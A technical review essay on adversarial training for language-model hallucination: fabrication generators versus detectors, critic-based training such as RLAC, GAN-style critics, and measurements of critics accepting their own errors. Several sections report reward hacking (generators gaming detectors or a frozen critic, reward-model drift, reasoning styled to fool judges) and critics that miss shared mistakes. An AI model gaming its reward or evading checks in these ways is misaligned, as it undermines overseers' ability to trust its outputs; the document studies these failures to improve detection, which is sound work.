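The method uses some external supervision, although the paper describes it as having none. The detector starts from RAGTruth's human labels, and the missing-answer gate needs questions with known answers. The paper's description is true of the written reasoning, which no person or stronger model supplied. Developers would need a different check to apply the method to summaries, since a summary has no single correct answer whose absence would reveal a fabrication.

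After the generator's turn, Yang and colleagues freeze it and collect the fabrications that earn a positive reward. They add a similar number of supported answers, which the base model writes when told to stick to the passages, and discard any that don't match the known answers. The detector then trains on this mixture, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

The detector gets no reward for finding the right span, because a small generator can't reliably mark its own fabrications. A detector that flags the word "Crookes" in "Crookes died in 1905" gets the same reward as one that flags the year. Yang and colleagues report only verdicts, so we don't know whether self-play makes the detector better or worse at locating the error.

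### How much the detector gained

The main test uses RAGTruth's 450 held-out prompts, each with responses from six models. The errors in these responses occurred naturally, so a gain means that practice on deliberate fabrications carried over to them. The table gives F1 for each task, followed by averages over the three tasks. All the rows except GPT-4o's are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Data-to-text | Average F1 | Precision | Recall |
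|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, before self-play | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.1 | 79.6 | 63.1 |
| After round 1 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 77.1 | 69.9 |
| After round 2 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| After round 3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning | 62.3 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Without reasoning, before self-play | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 77.4 |
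| Without reasoning, after round 1 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 80.1 |

After three rounds of training, the detector with reasoning matched GPT-4o on average, though GPT-4o was better on summaries and data-to-text and much worse on questions. Most of the gain came in the first round. The third round added half a point, which could be due to chance, and the paper gives no margins of error.

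About three-quarters of the total gain came from data-to-text, although the detector had trained only on questions. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that its improved reasoning transfers between tasks. But the gain could also come from the detector simply flagging more responses, which can raise F1 on data-to-text because bad responses are so common there. Self-play raised the share of bad data-to-text responses it caught from 61% to 77%, while precision fell from 88% to 86%.

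In Niu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-turbo caught every bad data-to-text response with a precision of 64.3%, so bad responses make up at most 64.3% of this part of the test. A detector that flagged everything would therefore have an F1 of at most 78.3%. The true values are probably not much lower, since 68.6% of data-to-text responses in the whole collection contain an error. The trained detector may have started below the score for flagging everything and finished a few points above it. It did become more useful, since its precision of 86% is far higher than flagging everything would achieve, but the 9-point rise in F1 probably overstates how much better it became at telling good responses from bad.

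*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) raises a related concern about RAGTruth. Errors are much more common in data-to-text than in the other tasks, so incidental features of a task can correlate with the label, and a detector might learn to recognise the task instead of the error. Separate scores for each task, like those above, make this easier to spot than a pooled score.

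The average precision of the detector with reasoning fell by 2.4 points over the three rounds. Some of its apparent false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth with a re-annotated version and finds 1,546 cases where the two disagree. In 676 of these, the original annotators marked no errors and the new version marks at least one. In one case, the source reports an illness among 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response has "100 passengers and 5 crew". A detector that caught this error would lose precision under the original labels. Nobody has rescored the self-play detectors with the new labels, so we can't say how much of the fall this explains.

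The detector without written reasoning was better throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning on RAGTruth's human labels gave it an average F1 of 78.9%, 4.6 points higher than the detector with reasoning had after three rounds. One round of self-play then raised its F1 to 80.5% without lowering average precision. The same procedure raised the F1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 77.3% to 78.4%. These results, with gains of 1 to 2 points from self-play, are more relevant to a developer who already has human labels for their tasks.

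Yang and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter detector on LLM-AggreFact, which now has eleven datasets, using a version from which other researchers had removed ambiguous and mislabelled examples. The detector's average macro-F1 rose from 82.5% to 83.8% after one round of self-play and to 84.4% after two. They compare this with published averages of 86.4% for FaithLens and 86.1% for GPT-5.2, but those averages include a twelfth dataset. On the same eleven datasets, FaithLens averages about 86.8% and GPT-5.2 about 86.4%, so the self-play detector is about 2.4 points behind FaithLens. About half of this gap comes from one set of news summaries, on which the self-play detector scored 71.4% and FaithLens 84.9%. Still, the self-play detector has half as many parameters as FaithLens and was not trained on explanations from a stronger model.

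The detector's scores rose on some datasets and fell on others. On the RAGTruth portion, its score fell from 93.5% to 88.1% over the two rounds, perhaps because the fabrications shifted it away from the human-labelled examples it had started with.

### Freezing the generator and removing the gates

The gains might have come from extra training alone rather than from the generator adapting. To check, Yang and colleagues reran the LLM-AggreFact experiment with the same amount of reinforcement learning, but used the untrained base model as the generator in both rounds.

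| Generator | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the detector | 82.5% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Frozen | 82.5% | 83.3% | 73.6% |

In the first round, the frozen generator was almost as good as the trained one. In the second round, further training on the frozen generator's output lowered the detector's score by 9.7 points, with losses on all eleven datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains over several rounds come from adapting the generator.

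The result shows that extra training alone was not enough, but it is odd that the detector got worse. If the frozen generator's fabrications had merely become too easy to detect, the detector should have stopped improving, so something must have taught it wrong verdicts.

Mislabelled examples are one possible explanation for the fall. Once a detector recognises the real fabrications every time, a larger share of the remaining disagreement between its attempts will come from supported answers wrongly labelled as fabrications. Training then rewards the attempts that reject supported answers. This would happen less with the trained generator, because the gates had taught it to write answers that were really unsupported. If so, some of its advantage comes from cleaner labels rather than harder fabrications. A test using a frozen generator whose output people had checked for correct labels would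 separate the two effects. The paper also reports only one run of each kind, and a second run might not show such a large fall.

Another experiment removed the safeguards against reward hacking. For each version, Yang and colleagues generated answers to 500 held-out questions and read ten of them to check whether they were really fabrications.

| Version | Real fabrications | Answers with a positive reward |
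|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 9 of 10 | 91 of 500 |
| No penalty for trivial answers | 7 of 10 | 277 of 500 |
| No gates | 0 of 10 | 500 of 500 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 500 of 500 |

Without the gates, the generator stopped fabricating and gave supported answers instead. Ten answers are enough to show this, since a true rate near 90% would almost never produce zero out of ten. But with so few answers, nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, so a substantial share of the training labels could be wrong even with every safeguard. The difference between nine and seven could easily be chance, so the effect of the trivial-answer penalty on the quality of the fabrications is uncertain.

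The safeguards also reduce the amount of usable training data. With all of them in place, fewer than one answer in five earned a positive reward and could be used to train the detector.

The paper reports an average reward of 1.000 in this experiment for the versions without gates, which doesn't fit its published formula. The formula gives at most 0.9 for any answer, and zero for an answer that the detector never flags. The average would be 1.000 if unflagged answers earned the full reward, so the experiment may have used a slightly different rule, under which supported answers would have earned even more reward.

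### Subtracting an inaccurate model during decoding

Yang and colleagues use their generator only for training, and warn that someone could misuse it to write falsehoods that are hard to detect. A deliberately inaccurate model can also help a chat model while it writes. *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Sheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model and steers the chat model away from words to which that model assigns high probability. This method aims to make the output factually true rather than supported by a given document.

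At each step, the method scores a possible next token $x_t$ by

$$F_t = \log p_{\text{chat}}(x_t) - \lambda \log p_{\text{weak}}(x_t),$$

where $p_{\text{weak}}$ is the inaccurate model's probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Only tokens that the chat model itself considers reasonably probable are eligible. Without this restriction, a nonsensical token could win merely because the inaccurate model gave it a probability close to zero.

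In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in Cleveland was built. The correct answer is 1995, but models often give 1986, so the answer depends on the digit after "19". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chat model gives "8" a probability of 0.5 and "9" a probability of 0.4, while the inaccurate model gives them 0.7 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are $\log(0.5/0.7) \approx -0.34$ for "8" and $\log(0.4/0.1) \approx 1.39$ for "9", so the correction leads to the right answer. If the inaccurate model instead gave "8" a probability of 0.3 and "9" a probability of 0.6, the scores would be about 0.51 and −0.41, and the correction would strengthen the mistake. The method therefore works only if the inaccurate model favors the particular falsehoods that the chat model is prone to produce.

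An earlier method, ICD, fine-tunes the inaccurate model on a fixed set of fabricated answers. Sheng and colleagues add adversarial training. They slightly shift the list of numbers that represents each input word in whichever direction makes the fabricated answer less probable, then train the model to give that answer anyway. The shifted inputs are off-distribution relative to the fine-tuning examples and don't correspond to real words. Nobody needs to read them, so this method can use gradients directly, unlike a generator that has to produce text.

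The chat model was Llama-2-7B-Chat. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it ranked a correct answer first 37.6% of the time with ordinary decoding, 46.3% with ICD and 50.1% with the new method. Replacing the new method's adversarial shifts with random ones reduced its score to 38.3%, so the direction of the shift matters. On most other tests the gains over ICD were small, such as 0.3 points on each of two sets of factual questions. The exception was a set of 236 expert questions, on which accuracy rose from 68.6% to 78.8%.

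These figures come from the best setting for each test, chosen after the results were known. The largest shift that Sheng and colleagues tried gave the 78.8% on expert questions but only 40.8% on TruthfulQA, well below ICD's score. The smallest shift gave the 50.1% on TruthfulQA but only 69.9% on expert questions. A developer would have to choose one setting in advance, and no tested setting produced both large gains.

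## Training the generator to withstand a critic

A better detector can filter a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from making the same mistakes. The adversarial loop can also train the generator that people will eventually use. This generator tries to answer well rather than following instructions to be wrong. A critic looks for the worst fault in each answer, and training makes the answer more probable if the critic fails to find one. Over time, the generator's text moves off-distribution from its starting model. This shift is desirable only if it makes the text more accurate, not just harder to criticise.

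The clearest example is *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for "reinforcement learning with adversarial critic", which first appeared in November 2025. The method is meant for tasks such as writing a biography or a program, where a good response has to meet more requirements than it is practical to check.

### From every requirement to the worst one

Let $C(s)$ be the set of requirements that come with a request $s$, such as "the year of birth is right". Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if the response $a$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. A fully correct response meets every requirement, so the generator $\pi_g$ should maximise

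$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_g}\Big[\prod_{c \in C(s)} R(s,a,c)\Big].$$

A product of zeros and ones is 1 only if every factor is 1, and the same is true of their minimum. The product therefore equals $\min_c R(s,a,c)$, the result for the worst requirement. This changes the job from checking everything to finding one failure, which a critic can attempt directly. The critic $\pi_c$ reads the request and the response, then names one requirement. Since an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it,

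$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_c}[R(s,a,c)] \;\geq\; \min_{c \in C(s)} R(s,a,c),$$

and the two sides are equal if the critic always names an unmet requirement when there is one. Minimising over critics thus gives the same result as minimising over requirements, and the original goal becomes a game:

$$\max_{\pi_g} \min_{\pi_c} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_g,\,c \sim \pi_c}\big[R(s,a,c)\big].$$

The equivalence holds only if the critic finds a fault in every faulty response. If it finds one 60% of the time, a faulty response gets an average reward of 0.4 instead of 0.

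The training would probably not work with a perfect critic. An eight-sentence biography by the untrained 8-billion-parameter model in these experiments has about 12 wrong facts and 23 correct ones. A perfect critic would reject nearly all such biographies, leaving almost no accepted ones to compare them with. A critic that picked one fact at random to challenge would accept about 65% of the biographies. Its average verdict on each would equal the share of facts that are correct, so biographies with fewer errors would get more reward on average. Wu and colleagues similarly note that raising more objections to each response leaves fewer surviving responses to train on.

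### A biography with one false date

Suppose the generator writes four sentences about William Crookes, the chemist from the earlier example:

1. Crookes was born in London in 1832.
2. He discovered thallium in 1861.
3. Queen Victoria knighted him in 1897.
4. He died in 1905.

Only the last sentence is wrong, since he died in 1919. The critic works from its own knowledge and has to return a reason, the number of the worst sentence, and the false claim, stated in at most eight words. The validator first checks that the sentence makes this claim, then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. The table gives the rewards for three possible objections.

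| Critic's objection | In the biography? | True? | Generator | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 4: Crookes died in 1905. | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| Sentence 2: He discovered thallium in 1861. | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence 1: Crookes was born in Paris. | No | Not checked | 1 | 0 |

Without the check on the wording, the critic could earn a reward by inventing a falsehood, such as the birth in Paris, and attributing it to the generator. Training doesn't penalize an error that the critic never names. If the critic disputes the discovery of thallium instead of the date of death, the biography counts as good and training makes it more probable, including the false date.

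The generator writes ten biographies of each person, and the critic raises four objections to each biography. DPO then trains the generator towards biographies that survived and away from those of the same person that did not. It likewise trains the critic towards objections that held up and away from those to the same biography that failed. Neither model sees the Wikipedia article, so the generator isn't told that the right year is 1919. If some of its ten biographies say 1919 and others 1905, the comparison favours 1919. If all ten say 1905, the generator can avoid the objection only by leaving the date out.

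The critic learns to choose better claims to dispute. One biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud described her as based in the United States and as the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic disputed that she was based in the United States. After training, it disputed the claim about the mosque, because the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

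### Accuracy and the number of checks

In the main experiment, the generator and the critic both started as Qwen3-8B. They trained on biographies of 120 people, and the test used 50 others. Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact in every biography, and with training against ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model. They scored the biographies with FactScore, which splits each text into short statements and gives the share that Wikipedia supports. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies.

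| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

For eight-sentence biographies, exhaustive checking made 5.7 times as many validator calls as RLAC, which checks only four of the about 30 claims in each biography. For four-sentence biographies, the ratio was 4.4. These counts don't include the compute used to run and train the critic.

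The lead in accuracy is less certain than the saving. RLAC's biographies contained 0.8 fewer wrong facts than those of FactTune-FS, but also 0.8 fewer correct ones. The 8-billion-parameter figures also have no margin of error. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B three times with each method. RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the lead is probably real for that model. On articles about common medical conditions, RLAC scored 0.955 and FactTune-FS 0.945, up from 0.909 before training.

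Checking less could work as well as checking everything, perhaps partly because exhaustive checking counts some claims repeatedly. For example, it can extract "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer" and "is a renowned Hong Kong singer" as separate facts from a sentence calling Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor.

Training gave the generator no information about the 50 people in the test, so it must have learned to use its existing knowledge more carefully, not learned new facts about them. The counts fit this explanation, since wrong facts fell by nine per biography while correct ones rose by only two. Part of the measured gain might not reflect better accuracy, because the fact-checker that served as validator also produced the final score. A generator that learned to write claims this checker wrongly accepts would do well in both training and the test. FactTune-FS had the same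 advantage, but ArmoRM did not.

A program can't be tested on every possible input, so the critic proposes one, and the validator runs it on both the generator's program and a reference solution. In one task, the generator wrote a function to resize a drawing canvas, but the function erased the drawing. The untrained critic missed the bug because it tested an empty canvas, which had no drawing to erase. The trained critic exposed it by enlarging a filled canvas. RLAC raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average across nine coding scores from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests. It ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

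### Drift that improves accuracy and drift that doesn't

To see whether the generator's drift was worthwhile, Wu and colleagues plotted FactScore against KL divergence from the starting model during training. FactScore has the same role as the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it comes from looking facts up.

Under RLAC, KL divergence and factual accuracy rose together. FactScore started at 0.653, dipped to 0.641 early on, when the critic's objections were often trivial or wrong, and then reached 0.889. Under ArmoRM, KL divergence also rose, but accuracy improved much less. The curves looked similar with a Llama model instead of Qwen. A strict KL penalty would have limited the drift under both RLAC and ArmoRM. RLAC doesn't hold the generator close to its starting point over the whole run, because after each round it replaces the reference model in the DPO loss with a newer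 generator.

Wu and colleagues call the drift under ArmoRM reward hacking. The best evidence is from the shorter biographies. With the 8-billion-parameter model, ArmoRM lowered FactScore from 0.696 to 0.654. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it led the generator to put about 23 facts, instead of 16, into four sentences, with hardly any change in accuracy. However, ArmoRM also rewards qualities other than accuracy. The curves show that the drift did not improve accuracy much, but readers might still have preferred the new biographies for other reasons, and no readers were surveyed to find out.

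### Random labels and a frozen critic

Two further experiments, on eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-4B, each removed one part of the method. One replaced the validator's verdicts with random labels, and the other kept the critic frozen while the generator trained.

| Version | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random validator labels | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
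| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

With random labels, the generator ended slightly (0.012) below where it started. Repeated runs differ enough that the drop could be chance, but there was clearly no gain. The critic's objections help the generator only if something reliable separates the valid ones from the rest.

The frozen critic produced a slightly higher FactScore than the trained one, though this gap is also within the variation between runs. The number of claims differed far more than chance would explain. The generator made about 21.5 claims per biography with a frozen critic, 26.4 with a trained critic and 31.7 before training. With the frozen critic, it became more accurate by making fewer claims, and lost some correct ones along with the wrong ones. With the trained critic, it made about five more claims than with the frozen one, and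 nearly four of those were correct. Wrong claims lower FactScore, but including more information does not in itself raise it.

The theory does not predict this difference. A perfect critic would not penalize a biography for saying almost nothing, because the max-min game doesn't reward the generator for including facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to evade the frozen critic's fixed patterns of criticism. If that critic mostly challenged certain kinds of claims, the generator may have dropped them, but the paper doesn't report which facts disappeared.

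There is good evidence that the frozen critic stopped being useful. Late in training, the validator accepted only about 19% of its objections. In the test biographies from that run, 17.5% of the facts were wrong, so the critic was finding errors about as often as if it had picked facts at random. The validator still accepted about 40% of the trained critic's objections, although only 18% of its generator's facts were wrong. The comparison is rough, because the objections come from training and the facts from the test, but the difference between the two critics is large.

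Random labels are an extreme case, and a developer without a trustworthy validator would more likely use a language model as the validator. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, using a frozen copy of the same model as the validator. The copy saw the disputed claim and the original video or conversation, but not the response, and it was not told that a critic had chosen the claim. The table shows the change in score, in points, alongside the change from a simpler method, without a critic, in which the frozen copy judges each whole answer.

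| Task | Frozen model judges the answer | Critic, with frozen model as validator |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining people's intentions in videos | +2.08 | +1.50 |
| Recognising a speaker's sentiment | +2.49 | +2.29 |
| Recognising humour | −2.67 | −1.15 |
| Following a user's preferences | +2.01 | +10.55 |

The critic helped a great deal only with preferences. The evidence for a preference is often an explicit statement earlier in the conversation, so a critic that points to one claim gives the validator something definite to look up. The validator can't look up whether a remark is funny in the same way, and both methods left the model worse at judging this than before. Ong and colleagues built this version of RLAC as a baseline for their own method, and trained the critic on fewer responses than the original design would have used.

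### Two loops closer to generative adversarial networks

RLAC's critic has to be right about a particular claim. Two recent methods instead give the critic the discriminator's original task of telling real examples from generated ones.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic. A program cuts the generator's long reasoning into slices of about 320 tokens, and the critic says whether each slice is sound. The generator's reward is

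$$R_{\text{generator}} = R^m + R^s,$$

where $R^m$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $R^s$ is the share of slices that the critic accepts. The critic's own reward combines two terms with weights of 1 and 0.5:

$$R_{\text{critic}} = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1 - D(x))]\Big) + 0.5\,R^a.$$

The bracket is the objective from 2014. It rewards the critic for giving a high $D(x)$ to slices written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and a low one to the generator's slices. The other term, $R^a$, rewards verdicts that agree with whether the final answer was correct. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was 61.3% with both terms, compared with 60.2% with the bracket alone and 59.4% with $R^a$ alone. Combining them helped even though they appear to conflict when the generator writes a sound slice that leads it to a correct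 answer, since the bracket then rewards a low $D(x)$ while $R^a$ rewards a favorable verdict.

Before joint training, the critic learned to judge mathematics from slices that OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled as sound or unsound. In one published example, the generator claimed that every odd number and every multiple of 4 is the difference of two positive squares. The critic rejected the slice and correctly gave 4 as a counterexample, because $4 = 2^2 - 0^2$ and zero isn't positive. But it explicitly endorsed the claim about odd numbers, which fails for 1 for the same reason.

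Short slices often contain no error, and long ones nearly always contain at least one, so the critic learns little from either. Accuracy fell to 57.4% with slices of 160 tokens and 56.8% with 1,440. Liu and colleagues also warn that the critic may become more lenient while the generator learns to write steps that look plausible but have little substance. This could happen because the authorship term can teach style separately from logic. When they trained a critic to recognise the style of Google's Gemini and then trained a generator against it, experts' success at telling the generator's reasoning from Gemini's fell from 82.3% to 55.9%, close to guessing.

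*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trains a generator against a critic whose only task is to tell genuine reasoning by Alibaba's Qwen models from the generator's imitations. Companies often hide the reasoning of their best models and publish only the answers. The generator learns to write Qwen-style reasoning that leads to a given answer, so that a smaller Qwen model can learn from both the reasoning and the answer. In each of five rounds, generated reasoning that the critic mistakes for Qwen's becomes new training material for the critic, and the rest goes into preference pairs that train the generator.

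Wang first used a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had learned to recognize the generator's text by superficial features, which gave the generator nothing to learn from. The critic still scored well on held-out pairs, because the same features marked the generator's text there too. Wang concluded that a smaller model can't judge a larger one, and replaced the critic with one at least as large as the generator.

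That conclusion is too general. The 1.5-billion-parameter critic in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* improved a generator more than four times its size, and in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier games, much smaller critics worked better than one the size of the generator. Those critics had labels tied to correct answers, so they couldn't succeed just by recognising the author. In *TraceForge*, recognising the author is the whole task, so the critic can use any giveaway. A small critic may be more likely to learn only the easiest one, but Wang gives neither model's size and did not vary the task, so we can't tell whether the critic's size or the task explains the result.

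The results also show that authenticity has little to do with quality. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each piece of reasoning was genuine. The generator's reasoning averaged 0.54 before the adversarial rounds and 0.68 after them, while real Qwen reasoning averaged 0.66. When the critic picked the best of four candidates, the score rose to 0.82. A perfect imitation should score the same as real Qwen reasoning, so the much higher score suggests that the critic selects text that looks more typical of Qwen than Qwen's own reasoning does.

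A better test is whether a student model learns more from this reasoning. Wang trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,000 answers by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, paired with either Fable's own reasoning or the generated reasoning. The model trained on generated reasoning scored higher on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, at all five checkpoints, and finished at 59.5% against 52.4%. It also finished 3.7 points ahead on another coding test, but there the model trained on Fable's reasoning fell from 66% to 34% and recovered to 65% within a single run, so a 3.7-point gap is weak evidence of a difference. Wang did not train a student on reasoning generated before the adversarial rounds, so it is unclear how much the critic contributed.

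### Frozen and adapting critics

Adapting the critic requires extra training, so it matters how much it helps. Both RLAC and *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* have versions with a frozen critic for comparison.

| Experiment | Measure | Frozen critic | Adapting critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, biographies | FactScore | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| Wu and colleagues, programs | HumanEval | 92.1% | 93.3% |
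| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | AIME 2024 | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | AIME 2025 | 42.0% | 44.3% |

The programming result is weak evidence on its own, because the adapting critic's lead is two of HumanEval's 164 problems. When GPT-4o instead of a Qwen model wrote the reference solutions, the adapting version also scored 92.1%. The critics' performance is more informative. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the adapting critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic had begun to repeat small variations of its earlier tests.

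In mathematics, the untrained generator scored 54.0% on AIME 2024, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 56.3%. Adding the frozen critic raised the score by another 2.3 points, and letting the critic adapt added 2.7 more, so roughly half of the critic's benefit did not require adversarial training. The 2.7-point gain is less than one problem out of 30, but the figures average 30 attempts at each problem across three training runs, and AIME 2025 shows a similar gain.

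The clearest failure of a frozen critic comes from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, where small models learn to imitate GPT-5 Chat. The test was fair, since the critic had trained for two full passes on the small model's own output before it was frozen. After about 300 steps of training against it, the small model was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled GPT-5 Chat's. With an adapting critic, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. A frozen critic did less harm in the mathematics experiment, probably because half of the generator's reward depended on known answers instead of the critic.

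In the same imitation experiments, an adapting critic helped only if it was trained before the adversarial stage. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 with the full method but 49.0 without that earlier training, about the same as the 49.2 from plain imitation of GPT-5 Chat's answers. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains the critic alone for the first 20 steps, then shows it only those generated answers that have passed a separate correctness check. Without this filter, the critic could succeed by spotting wrong answers, which the check already catches, and training would do little to make it learn anything subtler.

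Once the generator matches the expert, a critic that labels single answers can only guess, as in the 2014 theory, and its rewards turn into noise. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reports unstable training for this reason. To fix this, it shows the critic an expert answer and a generated answer to the same question, and lets the critic declare a tie. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also warns that a generator and critic that adapt to each other can stabilise hallucinations they share, and that adaptation alone won't prevent this.

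## How often critics miss the errors that generators make

Researchers can measure how often a critic shares a generator's mistakes without any adversarial training. They collect the generator's ordinary errors, have the critic judge them and count how many it accepts. A high count has three possible explanations, and only the third depends on which model wrote the answers. The critic may accept nearly everything, the errors may be so well hidden that any critic would miss them, or the critic may have learned the same falsehoods as the generator and so accept answers that repeat them.

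Telling these explanations apart takes several critics and several generators. The table gives invented rates at which three models accept wrong answers, with each model serving as both critic and generator.

| Critic | A's errors | B's errors | C's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 70% |

Critic C is lenient, since it accepts 50% of A's errors where B accepts 30%. B's errors are hard to catch, since A accepts 50% of them but only 30% of C's. Each model also accepts 20 points more of its own errors than its leniency and their difficulty would predict. Testing only critic A would not reveal this, because A accepts 50% of both its own errors and B's. The extra 20 points appear only when A is compared with B, because both accept 30% of C's errors but B accepts only 30% of A's.

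### When two models choose the same wrong answer

On a multiple-choice test, two models share a mistake when they pick the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used this to compare more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they calculated

$$\Pr(\text{both choose the same option} \mid \text{both are wrong}).$$

The restriction to joint errors matters because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

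One set of answers came from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard on which 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42.3% and the chance level 12.7%.

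More accurate models more often gave the same wrong answer when both erred. The published regression for HELM predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 52% for two models each one standard deviation less accurate than average. Coming from the same company added 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture added another 8. Using a critic from another company therefore helps less than one might hope.

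These percentages cover only the questions that both models get wrong, so they are not rates of missed errors. Suppose a critic works out its own answer and accepts the generator's only if the two match. If the critic fails on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong, and 60% of those joint failures match, it accepts 30% of the generator's errors. Kim and colleagues tested the most accurate model from each company as this kind of critic. Each critic overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for models from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

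The chance level assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of a well-written test. If most people who don't know the answer choose the same wrong option, unrelated models will too, and their agreement then reflects a hard question more than a shared flaw. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate agreement, because two models that both give the true answer to a wrongly marked question count as agreeing on an error. Such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors, which could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

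### Six critics judging their own and each other's errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fills in a complete grid like the invented one above. Six open-weight models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered questions about medical images from five public datasets, such as which organ a scan shows or which side an abnormality is on. Another model marked the answers against the reference answers, and an expert who checked 100 of the marks agreed with 98. All six models then judged every wrong answer, given the image and the question but not the name of the model that wrote the answer. This produced 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers.

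When each model judged its own answers, it accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. The averages in the paper's main results table are slightly different and work out at about 73% of wrong answers accepted and 84% of right ones. Acceptance was therefore weak evidence that an answer was correct. Medical images seem to be a hard case. In a smaller comparison of five models, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on everyday images than on medical ones.

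To find out whether authorship also mattered, Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for each critic's leniency, how easily each generator's errors passed, and differences between questions. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a critic that accepts 70% of errors has odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. All six critics had higher adjusted odds of accepting their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

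A factor of 8.53 does not make acceptance 8.53 times as common. The table shows how the lowest and highest ratios would affect critics with different starting acceptance rates.

| Accepts others' errors | Own errors, ratio 2.32 | Own errors, ratio 8.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 68% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |

Even these figures probably overstate the average difference, because they are ratios for a given question, which are usually larger than ratios from pooled counts. In a separate test of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the critics accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For MedGemma, whose ratio was 8.53, the gap was 13 points.

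That test also checked whether models favour whatever they wrote. Models accepted their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers. The preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 12.0. Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference can't fully explain the result. The evidence for this is weaker than for the odds ratios, though. One critic, Gemma, had a difference of 26 points, and the other five averaged about 3. Critics that accept most correct answers also have little room to favour their own correct answers. When the comparison used odds, which partly allow for this, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and four were in the opposite direction.

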